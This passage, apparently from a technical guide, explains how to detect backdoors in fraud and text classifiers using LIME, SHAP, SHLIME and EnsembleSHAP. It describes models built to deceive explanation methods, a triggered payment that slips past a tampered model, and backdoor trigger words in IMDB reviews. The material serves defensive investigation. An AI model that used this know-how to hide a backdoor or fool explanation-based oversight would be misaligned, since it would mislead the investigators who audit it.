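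The discarded variants may matter most to someone looking for a backdoor. Suppose the reference data for the tampered fraud model contain no triggered payments. The model lets a variant with A, B and C through but sends the most similar real payments to an analyst, so the variant gets a low score. The filter would probably remove it, and the trigger would disappear from the explanation. The investigator should save what the filter removes and look for combinations that recur. Such a backdoor could also widen the gap even if nobody had tried to mislead the explanation method.

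### Combining LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine LIME and SHAP in the hope that one will work when the other fails. They tested the idea on COMPAS with a model designed to hide its use of race, and varied the quality of the deception, measured by an F1 score where 1 is perfect. SHAP began to fail gradually at about 0.5, while LIME worked until about 0.75 and then failed quickly.

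The one configuration with reported results, BASIC SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value. Its explanations stayed more than 80% accurate up to an F1 score of about 0.75, then got worse more gradually than LIME's. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited because the deception wasn't designed to fool the combined method. An adaptive attacker might do much better, as with the detectors of adversarial inputs.

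Multiplying LIME and SHAP values also hides their signs when both are negative. Chauhan and colleagues say that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative. On the triggered payment, LIME with equal weighting gives +0.45 for A and −0.25 each for B and C, while SHAP gives +0.189 for A and −0.342 each for B and C. The products are about +0.085 for A and +0.086 each for B and C, so all three features appear to raise the score by about the same amount. Anyone who saw only the products would miss that the gift message lowers the score, which is the most suspicious fact about it.

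It seems better to show the results of the two explanation methods side by side and investigate any conflict. Agreement is only modest evidence that the explanations can be trusted, because both methods use sampled inputs and the same tampering may affect both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also presents a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. Comparing the model's scores on real records with those of a trusted earlier version is a more independent check because it uses no sampled inputs.

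### Changing the input

The investigator should test whatever an explanation suggests by editing a real input and querying the model, as in the removal test from the section on LIME. They should write down the expected result first, so that they can't reinterpret the explanation to match the outcome. For the triggered payment, they might write that removing the gift message will raise the score well above 0.

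The edited record should be one that could occur in practice. This one could, because 45 of the 1,000 payments have A and C without B. If the investigator suspects the supplier, they should send test records through the same channel as ordinary payments, mixed in with them, and check that repeated queries get the same answer. A single edit confirms only what happens to that payment, so the investigator should repeat the edit on other payments and also make comparison edits like those in the section on backdoors.

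### An ensemble with a guarantee

*EnsembleSHAP* builds the safeguard into the classifier, which is an ensemble. A base model classifies many copies of an input, each showing only a random subset of its features, and the ensemble takes the majority vote as its prediction.

The triggered payment shows how this can stop a backdoor. Suppose the ensemble runs the model on two of the three features at a time, with the other set to 0. The tampered model scores the payment 0.8 with A and B, 0.8 with A and C, and 0 with B and C. Two of the three votes send the payment to an analyst, so the backdoor fails.

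The votes also provide the explanation. If each subset has k features, a feature's importance is

importance = (1 / k) × (share of all subsets that contain the feature and vote for the winning decision)

A gets 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The total is 2/3, the winning decision's share of the vote. *EnsembleSHAP* proves that this method ranks features in the same order as Shapley values computed for the ensemble. Applying ordinary SHAP to an ensemble with 1,000 votes could take a million queries, because each of perhaps 1,000 altered inputs needs its own 1,000 votes. Reusing the existing votes instead adds about 0.03 seconds.

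An attacker who alters enough words can still win the vote, and the guarantee described in the section on adversarial inputs applies to that case. The explanation is guaranteed to reveal a smaller share of the altered words when the attacker may change more words, and a larger share when the explanation lists more words. The guarantee is probabilistic because the ensemble samples its subsets, and in the tests it held with 99% confidence. It applies even if the base model contains a backdoor, but it doesn't cover a supplier who controls the ensemble and could falsify the votes.

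In a test on IMDB film reviews with a planted backdoor, *EnsembleSHAP* listed the five most important words in each review. These included, on average, about 2.7 of the three trigger words, a recall of 0.892, compared with 0.491 for ordinary Shapley values. The comparison is imperfect because the Shapley values explained the base model instead of the ensemble, to save computing time. The difference in recall was also much smaller on two datasets of shorter texts, at 0.975 against 0.904 on SST-2 and 0.929 against 0.872 on news articles.

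The same experiments show why a deletion test needs a comparison with unaltered inputs. Deleting the 10% of words that *EnsembleSHAP* ranked highest changed the decision for 81% of the IMDB reviews with a trigger, but also for 60% of the unaltered reviews.

### Who should see the explanation

Explanations can leak information about the model and its training data. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, find out whether a record was in its training data or reconstruct private inputs. An investigator should therefore treat the explanation of a customer's payment as confidential, like the payment record, and show it only to people who need it.
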